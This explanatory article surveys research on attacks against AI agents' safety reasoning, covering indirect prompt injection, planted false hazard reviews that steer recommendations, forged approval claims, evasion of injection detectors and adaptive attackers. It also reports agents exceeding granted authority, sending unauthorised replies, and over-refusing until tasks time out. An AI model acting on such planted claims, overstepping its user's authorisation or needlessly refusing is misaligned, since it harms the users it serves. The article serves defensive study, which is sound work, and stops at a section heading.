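# Attacks on an AI agent's safety reasoning

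## What an agent's safety reasoning is and how it can be attacked

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as email, a web browser or a command line, over many steps. At some steps, it matters whether the action could do damage and whether anyone with the authority to approve it has done so. The agent answers some of these questions itself, and a second model or a person answers others. Each answer is a safety judgment, and an agent's safety reasoning is the chain of these judgments between a request and an action. An attacker who can place text where the agent will read it can try to corrupt those judgments.

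### How an agent reads, decides and acts

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model that works in a loop. The model receives a goal from a person, splits it into smaller tasks, calls a tool, reads the result, revises its plan and repeats until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. The definition also specifies that people check on the agent far less often than it acts. A person can read a chatbot's mistaken answer before anything is done with it, but an agent may have already moved money by the time anyone sees its mistake.

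Suppose an email assistant that can read the inbox and issue payments works for an employee in a finance office. The employee asks it to work through the morning's requests. One message asks for a travel refund and states that the request "has been approved by the department head". Whether the request is legitimate depends on whether the department head really approved it. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) uses this message as an example of a problem that doesn't involve hidden commands.

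When the assistant decides what to do, its context contains the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request, the message itself and the results of earlier tool calls. The model receives all of this as one run of text. Older software had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's input in a separate slot that the database never executes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this fix doesn't work for language models. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and it has no separate slot for data. Developers can label untrusted text or train the model to give it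 less weight, but the model still has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

Even perfectly separating data from instructions would not settle whether the agent should issue the refund, because the context also contains claims. The sentence about the department head is a claim rather than an order, and the right action depends on whether it is true.

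### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection is the usual name for text planted in content that an agent will read, to change what the agent does. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They showed that a stranger could reach the model through a web page, an email or a code library, whereas earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They tried this on applications they had built around OpenAI's models, on the code assistant GitHub Copilot, and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read whatever page the user had open. Text in a page's hidden comments was enough to steer Bing Chat. These demonstrations used prepared content and produced no success rates.

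Greshake and colleagues also distinguished between two kinds of attack, which later work often failed to do. In most of their demonstrations, the planted text gave the model a malicious side task, such as coaxing the user into revealing a name. In others, the model still performed the search or summary the user had asked for, but did it wrongly.

### Four places where someone judges safety

In the refund case, the agent makes the first judgment while planning, when it considers whether paying is risky and whether it has permission. In a self-check or verifier step, the same model on a second pass, or another model, may then compare the planned payment with evidence such as a travel record. Many systems also add a screening model, a separate model that allows or blocks the agent's proposed actions. Vendors often call this a guardrail or monitor. Finally, a person, perhaps the employee, sees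 a request to confirm the payment and clicks yes or no.

An attacker can influence each of these judges through what they read. A verifier that rereads the email reads the same sentence about the department head. A person who sees only the agent's summary depends on that summary being accurate. Syed and colleagues list two further weaknesses in human review: approval fatigue, where people who face many requests stop examining them, and automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output. A Google DeepMind taxonomy of attacks on agents, summarised in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*, lists the human supervisor as a target alongside the agent's perception, reasoning, memory and actions.

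*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) gives a reason why all four judges are exposed. A filter can learn to recognise harmful text from a chatbot because the harm is in the words, but the harm in an agent's action depends on whether the action exceeds the authority the user granted. The proposed action does not show what the user granted. An instruction to pay a refund reads the same whether the department head approved it, refused it or never heard of it. A judge must therefore learn what was authorised from a source the attacker cannot write to, or else rely on the context, where the attacker may have supplied that information.

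### A test for attacks on safety reasoning

Attacks on safety reasoning differ from related attacks in the false belief that the attacker must induce. "Belief" here means a statement that the agent treats as true when making a decision, with no claim about the model's inner life. In task hijacking, the false belief is about what the job is or whose instructions count, so the agent pursues another goal. In an attack on safety reasoning, the agent keeps its goal, such as processing refunds for its employer, but has a false belief about what is dangerous, what someone has permitted, or what a check has found.

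*Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) describes the closest published match. It defines reasoning hijacking as a change in the model's answer when the task instruction is intact and no planted text directly commands an answer or a new task. In one example, a mail filter still sorts spam as its user asked, but uses a false definition of spam that came in with the mail. Defences that look for a departure from the user's goal miss this attack because the filter is still pursuing that goal. The paper's category is wider than the one here, since its experiments also cover film reviews, and wrongly marking a review as positive is not an error of safety judgment.

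Surveys of agent security now make similar distinctions. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) separates threats to an agent's goal from threats to its reasoning, and notes that the reasoning can look plausible throughout even when the evidence has been manipulated. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) found attacks on reasoning, planning and decisions in 35 of the 85 papers it reviewed, far fewer than covered attacks on perception. That figure overstates how much research addresses safety judgments, since it includes goal hijacking and backdoors from training. The same review distinguishes manipulated reasoning from prompt injection, arguing that only prompt injection targets the agent's input. That distinction is hard to maintain for planted text, which can reach the reasoning only through the input. It is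 simpler to treat indirect prompt injection as the means of delivering the false belief.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to talk the model into something its developer has forbidden. In the attacks described here, the user is normally the victim. The false belief alone does not always distinguish the two, so one also has to ask who wrote the text. For example, an employee who lies to her own assistant about the department head's approval creates the same false belief as a stranger's email containing the same lie.

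Agents can also overreach when nobody is deceiving them. In experiments by Li and Zhao, undefended frontier models doing ordinary work kept to the least authority the task needed in under 15% of requests. The models rarely held back when unsure, and they tended to err towards more authority. If an agent would have overstepped anyway, an attack looks more successful than it was. A sound experiment therefore also runs the same task without the planted text and subtracts the failures that occur without it.

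### Borderline cases

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, do make that correction, and their benchmark includes some of the hardest cases to classify. They study planted instructions that ask for something close to a legitimate answer. In their example, a user wants a public workshop announcement written from planning notes, with private contact details left out. One attack changes the starting time from 10 to 11 o'clock, and another adds the organiser's private phone number. Small deviations like these succeed more often than crude ones. For one model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, at least one of three attempts succeeded on 36.7% of samples when the attacker wanted a plausible error and 18.4% when the attacker wanted a harmful addition, compared with 3.2% when the attacker wanted something chosen in advance and unrelated to the task.

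The altered starting time is a very small case of task hijacking. The model follows an instruction from someone with no right to give one, and no safety judgment is involved. The phone number is less clear, because the model could print it for either of two reasons. If it does so because the notes told it to, its false belief is again about whose instructions count. If it does so because the notes falsely stated that the organiser had agreed, it still accepts the user's task and rule, but the attacker has corrupted its judgment about permission. The same number leaks in both cases, but ignoring instructions in the notes would prevent only the first kind of leak.

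*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives another example. An agent asked to summarise an email thread also forwards it to every contact, because a message in the thread told it to. The survey classifies this as a case of false premises corrupting a plan. By the test, it is task hijacking, because the agent has taken on a second task. It would count as an attack on safety reasoning only if the agent had been misled about whether the user allowed the forwarding.

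An attacker can use a false identity either to hijack an agent or to forge an approval. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian observe that many attacks that look different work by making a false claim, such as about who is asking or under what authority, that would make the action proper if it were true. Text that claims to be from the system's operator and sets a new task is hijacking, while text that claims to be from the department head and permits a payment already under consideration is a forged approval.

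### Three ways a verdict goes wrong

A check can fail by letting a dangerous action through, as when the assistant pays a refund nobody approved. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that pass. A check can also fail by blocking a harmless action, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Attackers can exploit false positives too. Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) found in *Voluntary Servitude* that a fabricated hazard in an ordinary-looking review can make an agent reject sound options and choose the attacker's, even though nothing in the review addresses the model.

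A safety check can also fail to reach a verdict in time. Greshake and colleagues described planted text that disables one of a model's functions or slows the model down with needless work. In April 2026, Google's security team reported that its search of the public web had found a site that lures AI readers to a page that streams text without end. The site's author probably wanted to keep crawlers away, but an agent's safety check that had to read such a page would also stall. When a check reaches no verdict, a system that fails open allows the action, and one that fails closed blocks it. An attacker who knows which default the designer chose therefore knows whether stalling the check will let a harmful action through or block a harmless one.

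Blocks and delays also happen without an attacker, which makes deliberate ones hard to spot. Li and Zhao cite tests of agents whose models were trained to resist injection. The models refused harmless steps, then refused again when the surrounding software retried, and the share of tasks that timed out rose from 13% to as much as 99%.

### How common planted instructions are

The largest public count of prompt injections on the web comes from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, roughly half of the October 2025 edition of the public archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They added pages from two services that scan internet-facing machines. Many matches were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection, so reviewers sorted them, partly in groups and partly one by one.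 They confirmed 15,387 of the 31,206 matches as injections, on 11,722 pages. Of those pages, 9,676 came from Common Crawl, or about eight for every million addresses searched, and they were on only 285 hosts.

Most of these injections are not criminal. In the Common Crawl portion, the sites' own operators had placed about four fifths of them. The most common purpose across the whole collection was to spoil the output of any AI system reading the page, followed by protecting content from reuse and exposing bots. Only 13 injections tried to extract data. About 87% of all the injections were invisible to human visitors. They rarely worked when Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise affected pages. Small models followed the planted instruction in 8% of trials on plain text, and closed commercial models did so in 0.6% of trials overall. In six of the 5,200 trials, a model pointed out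 the injection and complied anyway. These rates do not transfer directly to agents with tools, whose work is much more complex than summarising a page. Google also searched Common Crawl and found mostly pranks, search-engine promotion and attempts to deter AI readers, although the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections were attempts to replace the model's task outright, which is task hijacking. This figure is partly a result of their method, because the search phrases came from known attacks of that type. They call their count a lower bound on explicit injections. Google's search also began from known phrases. The refund message contains no such phrase, and it would be in a private inbox, which neither search covered. The two counts therefore don't show how often agents encounter false claims of danger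 or approval.

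## False warnings that turn an agent's caution against its user

A false warning describes a made-up hazard so that an agent, acting out of caution, does what an attacker wants. Suppose a tourist asks an agent to find a diving centre. The agent reads a review claiming that the best-known centre in town let its safety certification lapse. The owner of a rival centre posted this lie. If the agent believes it, it will send the tourist elsewhere, as a careful friend would.

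Unlike a hidden command, such a review does not have to address the model. The agent still takes orders only from the tourist and is looking for a good diving centre, but it is wrong about which centre is dangerous. A person reading the same page could make the same mistake.

A false warning makes the agent rule out certain options. The attacker profits when the agent then chooses from the remaining options, which include the attacker's own listing. Zendel and colleagues call this attack "voluntary servitude" because the agent serves the attacker by following its own safety judgment. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) covers a different attack, in which planted risk language makes a model refuse a harmless question but doesn't steer it toward another choice.

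### The main experiment

The fullest test of false warnings comes from Zendel and colleagues. They used 500 travellers' questions, 50 for each of ten travel services, including diving centres, taxi drivers, cooking classes and wineries. For each service, the agent received one page of reviews and listings, a few thousand tokens long. A quarter of the reviews came from the attacker and promoted LocalGems, a fictitious company. The attack succeeded if the agent named LocalGems as its first or only recommendation. Another language model graded the answers. A person regraded 100 of them without seeing the model's grades and agreed with it on the outcome in 90% of cases.

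The experimenters replaced the planted reviews with the same number of other texts, in the same place on the page, to find out what about the reviews had influenced the agent.

| Planted text | Answers with LocalGems as first choice |
|---|---|
| Injected instructions | 66.0% |
| False safety hazard | 60.4% |
| Complaint of ethical misconduct | 8.2% |
| Praise for LocalGems, no complaint | 6.8% |
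| Nothing | 0.7% |

The last row shows that agents almost never picked LocalGems when left alone, so nearly all of the 60.4% is the attacker's doing. The misconduct complaint tests whether any accusation against the competitors would have been enough. It was not, since 8.2% is statistically indistinguishable from the 6.8% for plain praise. The false hazard beat the misconduct complaint for all ten services and on all four models in the comparison, by 22.8 to 84.4 percentage points. (The runs with praise and with nothing planted covered only three of those four models, so the bottom of the table doesn't quite match the top.)

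This control shows that the content of the accusation matters, but not that safety training made the models unusually sensitive to claims of danger. A traveller who reads that a jeep operator's vehicles are dangerous has a better reason to book elsewhere than one who reads that its owner behaved unethically. The models may have weighed the claims much as a sensible reader would, and erred only in not considering whether they were genuine. Zendel and colleagues leave open which stage of training produces the response, and suggest testing one model at successive stages to find out.

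The grading model also recorded how each successful attack worked. On four of the six models in the study, the agent ruled out a legitimate provider in 97% to 99% of successful attacks, and on the other two it did so in 70% to 75%. These figures are less reliable than the success rates because the person and the grading model agreed much less about the agent's reasoning (0.48) than about its final choice (0.74), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

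Writing a quarter of the reviews on a page is a lot of work for an attacker. In a smaller test with two models and one service, four planted reviews among 120 succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 78% for 32. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite chose LocalGems in nearly every trial with either number, so the effect of adding reviews could be seen mostly in Grok 4.3, where success rose from 52% with four to 64% with 32. Fake upvotes on the attacker's reviews changed the success rate by at most seven percentage points.

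### Caution or credulity

The same study included two lies that warned of no hazard. One was an official body's endorsement of LocalGems, and the other was a reviewer's detailed comparison that favored LocalGems. The table gives each lie's success rate on each model.

| Model | False hazard | False comparison | False endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 86.5% | 73.5% | 90.7% |
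| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.7% | 87.9% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 74.9% | 85.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% | 85.5% | 75.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.7% | 73.6% | 68.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5% | 9.3% | 4.0% |

The first column averages 66%, higher than the 60.4% of the matched comparison, which left out two of these models.

On five of the six models, every kind of lie worked more than half the time, and on four of them the false comparison worked best. Those models accepted almost any detailed review, so an attacker had no particular need to exploit their caution. The endorsement and the comparison almost never worked on the sixth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but the false hazard still worked in more than a fifth of trials. This is the paper's best evidence that a model can be hard to persuade in general and still be vulnerable to false reports of danger, though it comes from a single model.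 If the pattern holds for others, false warnings will matter more as developers make agents harder to fool by ordinary means.

### Success behind a detector

Many deployed agents have an injection detector, a classifier that scans incoming content for signs of prompt injection. Zendel and colleagues ran their planted texts through two such detectors, an open classifier from ProtectAI and the commercial service Lakera Guard. They multiplied each attack's success rate without a detector by its pass rate, the share of its texts that the detector labelled harmless.

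With no detector, false warnings succeeded 60.4% of the time and injected instructions 66.0%. Lakera Guard passed 78% of the false warnings but only 16% of the injected instructions. Multiplying these rates gives estimated success rates of 47.1% and 10.6%, so false warnings are about 4.4 times as effective behind this detector. ProtectAI's classifier passed every false warning and 54% of the injected instructions, for a ratio of 1.7. The experimenters had not adjusted their texts to get past either product. Lakera Guard also flagged 8% of the genuine reviews, so it may have caught some of the other 22% of false warnings by chance.

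These products are estimates, because nobody ran the agents with the detectors switched on. They assume that texts that pass a detector are as persuasive as texts that don't, and that a page's planted reviews all pass or all fail together. A detector that screens reviews one at a time might remove most and leave a few. Four planted reviews worked well on a page of 120, so a few may be enough, in which case both estimates could be too low. False warnings very probably have the advantage when a detector is in use, but the ratio of 4.4 is less certain.

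False reviews have this advantage because a detector of this kind looks for text that addresses commands to a model, and a false review contains none. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues more generally that for well-developed attacks, including one that falsely claimed authorisation, spotting malicious input becomes as hard as spotting a lie. The filter often lacks the context to do that. For example, a classifier that sees only the sentence about the diving centre's certification cannot tell whether the certificate lapsed.

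### Browsers and search

In the main experiment, Zendel and colleagues gave the models a page directly. To test whether finished products behave the same way, they put a page with planted reviews on a live site and asked four browser agents for a recommendation, 20 times for each attack.

Microsoft Edge with Copilot chose the attacker's listing in every trial with the false warning and in 20% of trials with injected instructions. Perplexity's Comet chose it in 60% of trials with the false warning and in none with injected instructions. For OpenAI's Codex browser, the rates were 20% and 0%, but 20% was only four of 20 trials, so the difference could be chance. Brave's assistant chose the listing every time under both attacks. The results don't include rates for pages without an attack, so it is unclear how much the attacks influenced Brave's assistant. The trials still establish that false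 warnings can work on commercial products, whose makers add their own instructions and filters.

Many agents search a collection and read the few pages returned by a retriever, the program that picks out relevant documents, rather than a page the user has open. For questions about taxi drivers and jeep tours, the experimenters mixed two pages containing planted reviews with seven or eight clean ones and had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite answer from what the retriever found. The attack succeeded on 30% to 57% of all questions with a retriever that matches keywords and on 1% to 31% with one that compares meanings, almost entirely because the keyword retriever returned planted pages more often. When a planted page was returned, the agent chose LocalGems in roughly half to two thirds of cases in every setting with enough cases to measure. The attack had succeeded 98% of the time on the same two services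 when the model received the planted page directly, so the clean pages seem to have weakened it.

### The corroboration rule

The attack depends on the agent ruling out an honest provider, so Zendel and colleagues wrote a defence aimed at that step, a short addition to the agent's standing instructions. Under these instructions, the agent treats a safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of the sources make it, or if the accounts behind it closely resemble one another in wording, timing or structure. The agent may mention an unverified claim, but it must find independent corroboration before discarding a provider on safety grounds. Until then, it weighs that provider on its merits.

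They tested the rule with three models and three of the ten services, on 450 answers. Success fell from 68.4% to 3.6%. Grok 4.3 went from 64.7% to 0.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 52.7% to 1.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 88.0% to 8.7%. (Claude Haiku's starting rate is far above its 22.5% across all ten services, so these three were easier ground for the attacker.)

The agents cited the hazard almost as often with the rule (98.4% of answers) as without it (99.8%), but they ruled out a legitimate provider in only 4.0% of answers with the rule, compared with 90.9% without it. An agent following the rule still reads that the diving centre's certificate has lapsed, and may tell the tourist about the claim, but it treats the claim as a reviewer's allegation and keeps the centre on the list. This is also better evidence than the grading model's labels that the attack works through the elimination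 step, because the experimenters intervened on that step and the attack mostly stopped working.

The same figures include a harm that the success rate leaves out. Without the rule, the agents ruled out an honest company in 90.9% of answers but chose LocalGems in only 68.4%. So in at least a fifth of answers, the false warning got an honest company ruled out without getting LocalGems recommended. Someone who only wanted to damage a competitor would count those answers as successes too.

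### Real warnings and manufactured agreement

Every planted warning in that test was false, so a terrible instruction, to disregard all safety claims, would have scored about as well as the corroboration rule. Under that rule, even a true report that a tour company's brakes are failing has to wait if it is the first, because it comes from a single source. Zendel and colleagues acknowledge this problem but did not measure it. A fair test would include pages with real hazards and count how often the agent still recommends a dangerous company.

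How much the delay matters depends on what the agent would do otherwise. A tourist with five diving centres to choose from loses little by avoiding one because of a rumour, which is a reasonable argument for letting unverified warnings count if the replacement is at least as safe. In the attack, however, the agent knows only what the attacker wrote about the replacement. Agents might be able to act on early warnings at less risk if the rule also required independent evidence about the replacement before they switched to it. The published rule doesn't include this requirement, which would need its own test.

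The other untested case is an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and manufactures the agreement that the rule requires. The nearest measurement concerns false praise. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models shopping questions and a tool for searching 72,039 real web pages and 770 added pages promoting invented brands. They kept the brands and the false claims fixed and varied only how well supported the claims looked. The same claims appeared as bare assertions, in ordinary-looking guides and reviews, or with apparent backing from reports, ratings and certificates.

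When agents instructed to be wary of manipulated content met the false pages, they endorsed the invented brand in 28.6% of trials at the lowest level of apparent support, 36.3% at the middle level and 38.6% at the highest. They sought out and read independent evidence about the brand in about 17% of trials at every level, compared with about 2% for agents without the instruction. The checking overturned the false claim less often when the claim looked well supported, although very few trials allow that comparison.

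The instruction also helped some models much more than others. At the highest level, it lowered Claude Opus 4.8's endorsement rate from 51.6% to 33.3% and Kimi K3's from 35.9% to 18.8%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's only from 46.8% to 42.9%. It increased the text the models processed by about a quarter on average, and all ten gave slightly less useful answers. These percentages don't carry over to the corroboration rule, because Bi and colleagues tested a different instruction and a different kind of lie. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that the 3.6% would hold against an attacker who had read the rule.

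The rule is weak because the agent has to judge whether sources are independent by reading what they wrote. Review platforms ran into this problem years ago and moved to evidence outside the text, such as when accounts post and which accounts review the same businesses. An agent reading a web page normally can't see that evidence. Zendel and colleagues suggest that platforms could supply it, which would base the rule on evidence that an attacker can't simply write into a review.

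### Beyond travel bookings

Zendel and colleagues tested only consumer choices, and each trial ends with a single decision. They didn't test whether an agent that believes a false warning early in a long job still acts on it in later steps. They tested only a commercial motive, although the same method could steer someone towards a fraudulent service or malicious software. None of their six models is among the strongest of late 2026.

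Stronger models might do better, as one earlier result suggests. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), customers' agents chose among restaurants and contractors, and some sellers put alarming claims about their competitors in their own descriptions. The claims gained those sellers little from agents running GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and almost nothing from those running Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and two small open models were easier to manipulate. The two studies may differ because a seller who attacks competitors has an obvious motive, while a false review seems to come from a customer with nothing to gain. This is a guess, since neither study varied the apparent speaker alone.

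The closest evidence for work tasks comes from *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models in simulated workplaces with files, email and web access, over 64-turn conversations. Web pages that only displayed false data failed against every model, because the agents compared the pages with their own files and trusted the files. False regulatory alerts worked better. They presented the agent's correct data as a compliance risk, and Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced that data with the attacker's. As in the diving-centre attack, the agent had good reason to trust its own records but dropped them because keeping them seemed dangerous.

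Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted that alert. In another case, it recognised two similar pages as suspect because they gave instructions, but then accepted a false statement of a compliance problem and repeated it in a report to a senior manager. Wei and colleagues report these as case studies and give no overall success rate for compliance alerts, so the cases show that the attack can work on such tasks but not how often. They also found that agents caught a lone false source when the other sources contradicted it, but accepted a false value when several sources agreed on it. This is another reason to doubt that a rule requiring corroboration would work against an attacker who fakes several agreeing sources.

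Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, says that Claude may be the target of deception designed to trigger harmful interventions. Anthropic therefore prefers that Claude raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own. This guidance suits an agent that thinks it has uncovered a fraud and is considering calling the authorities. It helps less with false warnings, because booking a different diving centre isn't drastic and looks like the cautious choice. Raising concerns is still useful here. If the agent tells the tourist what the reviewer alleged, and that nobody has confirmed it, the tourist can phone the centre and then decide.

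OpenAI recommends designing agents on the assumption that some manipulation will succeed, and compares them with customer-service staff. A company expects some customers to lie to its staff, so it limits the refunds each employee can give. A booking agent could have a similar limit, such as having to ask the user before paying a company the user never mentioned. The false review might still change the agent's recommendation, but the tourist would see the unfamiliar name before the agent paid.

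## False claims that an action has been approved

A forged approval is a false claim or record that an authorised person has approved an action. For example, an email might tell a finance office's agent that the department head has approved a refund when the head never saw the request. Unlike a false warning, which makes an agent avoid something harmless, a forged approval makes it do something it shouldn't. The agent may notice no conflict with its instructions, because its user never ruled the action out and now appears to have permission for it.

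Benchmarks include few examples of this attack. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) contains 155 attacks on agents that use packaged instructions and scripts, and classes six of them as "approval and authority spoofing". Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran the most extensive experiments.

### What the agent has to establish

Before paying the refund, the assistant must determine who is speaking, whether that person may authorise the payment, and whether the approval covers this exact payment. The attack works if the assistant gets any of these wrong.

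The person who wants the money wrote the refund email, and the department head has said nothing. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, the business that deploys it and the user. It should treat instructions in emails, documents and tool outputs as information to weigh when deciding what those parties want. Anthropic also asks Claude to be more cautious about text that would unlock a behaviour than about text that would restrict one. This helps against forged approvals, but an agent that is easily persuaded to be careful is vulnerable to false warnings.

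However, models do not reliably identify who is speaking. The software around a model labels each piece of text as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers on models' internal states to measure which source a model registers for a text. When a text was labelled as coming from one source but written in the style of another, the models usually registered the source that matched the style. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

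Even when an agent knows who is speaking, it may not know what that person can authorise. A department head might be allowed to approve travel refunds but not salary changes, and the agent can't find this out by checking whether the payment tool works. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) distinguishes authorisation from technical permission, which means that the platform will not stop an action. If an engineer restarts another team's service without being asked, that counts as an incident even though the system allowed it. Access rights are coarse and change slowly, while people's assignments change by the hour, so an agent will often be able to do things that nobody has asked it to.

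Even a genuine approval from the right person can be used to justify more than it covered. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined 17 security advisories about products that had caused lasting effects outside the scope of an approval or policy, excluding cases of forgery. In 12 of them, nothing had changed since the approval, but the product did more than the approval covered. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after someone had changed a script, a setting or something else it depended on. The remedy is binding, which ties an approval to one exact action so that it cannot be used for another.

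### Two detectors and one changed clause

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested false claims of approval on an email assistant that could send replies. They used a language model to write 4,200 pairs of realistic business emails. The emails in each pair are identical except for one clause. In one version, the sender claims that the assistant already has authority to reply, for example under a company policy. In the other, the sender makes a neutral remark, such as that an automated reply would be fine. Both versions mention the assistant, so the mention alone doesn't distinguish them, and neither contains the commands typical of prompt injection.

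They ran all 8,400 emails through two injection detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, and measured how well each told the two versions apart. Each detector gives every email a suspicion score. The measure, called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen email with the false claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen email without it. A perfect detector gets 1, and a coin toss gets 0.5. Prompt Guard got 0.43, so it was slightly more likely to give the neutral email the higher score. Prompt Guard 2 got 0.59. AUROC covers every possible alarm threshold, so changing the threshold would not have made either detector useful for catching these claims.

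The task was partly unfair to the detectors because they saw only the email, and whether the claim is false depends on what the user told the assistant. A classifier trained to find claims of authorisation could probably separate these emails by their wording, but it would also flag true claims, which are common in office email. The scores are good evidence against relying on these two products to catch forged approvals, but they don't show that the clause is impossible to recognise.

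### A model trained to resist injection

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then gave the emails to two agents. One ran on Llama 3.3 70B and the other on Meta-SecAlign (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a version of the same model trained to ignore instructions planted in data. In half the trials, the user asked only for something like a summary, so the agent should not have sent anything. In the other half, the user authorised replies. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent sent a reply.

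| User's request and email | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Read only, neutral email | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Read only, false approval | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Reply authorised, neutral email | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Reply authorised, false approval | 97.7% | 99.8% |

When the email contained a false approval, the model trained to resist injection sent unauthorised replies in 88.2% of trials, compared with 54.0% for its base model. These rates were only 3.1 and 4.2 percentage points higher, respectively, than with neutral emails, so nearly all of these replies would have been sent anyway. The experiment is therefore better evidence of agents answering emails when their user wanted a summary than of the effect of false approvals.

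Two features of the set-up probably encouraged them. Some of the neutral emails invite an automated reply, and there was no third version without the invitation to show how much it contributed. The agent also had standing instructions to send a reply without checking with the user whenever sending was appropriate, based on the user's instructions, verified policies and ordinary norms of communication. An agent told to ask when in doubt might have done better.

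Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest two possible reasons why the trained model did worse. The training may have suppressed only the model's response to the typical form of an injected command. Or it may have rested on the simpler assumption that outside content should never lead to action, which conflicts with standing instructions that sometimes allow it.

The training method fits the idea that the model learned about form. Chen and colleagues took ordinary requests, such as a request for a recipe, and inserted an unrelated instruction into the accompanying data, such as a question about the origins of yoga. They then trained the model to prefer an answer to the original request over an answer to the inserted one. This method doesn't teach a model to consider who authorised an action. That would explain why the training didn't help, but not why unauthorised replies rose by about 35 points.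 The idea of a simpler world fits the numbers less well, since a model that had learned never to act on outside content should have sent fewer replies. Perhaps the training made the model follow its trusted instructions more readily, including the one to send replies directly. A rerun with different standing instructions could test this guess.

In another test, the agents had to summarise emails and flag anything suspicious. The emails contained 4,300 injections that people had written for a public contest. Neither agent sent a reply to any of them, but the base model flagged 89.8% of the injections and the trained model only 54.6%. The training method is a plausible cause. Chen and colleagues produced the preferred answers by giving the model each request with the injection removed, so those answers never mention it. A model that learns well from them will ignore an injected command without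 reporting it, and the user won't find out that somebody is attacking the inbox.

All of these comparisons involve only one model, Llama 3.3, and its trained version, Meta-SecAlign. The training did reduce the attacks it was designed to stop, cutting their success rate from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo, a standard test of injected commands against agents. Chen and colleagues have also applied the recipe to other models, including Llama 4 Scout and two from the Qwen family, so other researchers could repeat the paired-email test on those. Until they do, the rise in unauthorised replies could be specific to Llama 3.3.

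Small details of such training can have large effects. When Chen and colleagues always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, the model learned to identify planted instructions by their position instead of their source. It ignored whichever instruction came last, even if it was the user's own request, and completed only 15.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. Varying the position raised that to 84.5%.

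### An attacker who can revise

The fixed set of emails in the paired test hardly worked on a stronger agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which sent an unauthorised reply in 0.67% of cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then tried an adaptive attacker, also Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 150 scenarios in which the user had not authorised the agent to send anything. The attacker knew the agent's standing instructions and could revise its email after getting feedback on each of the agent's responses. It had three separate runs of up to 15 rounds per scenario, and in 96.7% of scenarios at least one run produced a reply.

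Revision explains only part of this increase, because the attacker had good advance information and its first email already worked in 61.4% of cases, before it got any feedback. A test that uses only a fixed set of emails can therefore make an agent look far safer than it is.

The attack worked by changing the agent's belief about who was speaking. In its written reasoning about an original email, the agent identified the authorisation as the sender's claim and refused. After the revisions, it still followed the correct rule, to obey the user and not the sender, but it mistook the sender's claim for the user's own word. Ye and colleagues found that models judge the source of a text by its style, and one would expect such models to make this error, though Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian did not examine the model's internal states.

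The 96.7% figure allows for up to 45 emails per scenario, and a real user might notice dozens of odd messages. But the best emails also worked on other agents without further changes, succeeding in 92.6% of cases against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4. An attacker could therefore test emails on one agent and send the victim only those that worked.

In a variant of the experiment, the attacker could argue that a reply would be in the user's interest but could not claim that anyone had approved it. These arguments rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded in 79.0% of cases on GPT-5.2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat the GPT-5.2 figure as only indicative because the attacker often broke the rule and claimed permission anyway. In one run, the agent responded to the false claim by pointing out that it had no record of the supposed arrangement, and it became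 more guarded. A forged approval therefore doesn't help the attacker if the agent keeps track of who is making the claim.

### How software loses track of the speaker

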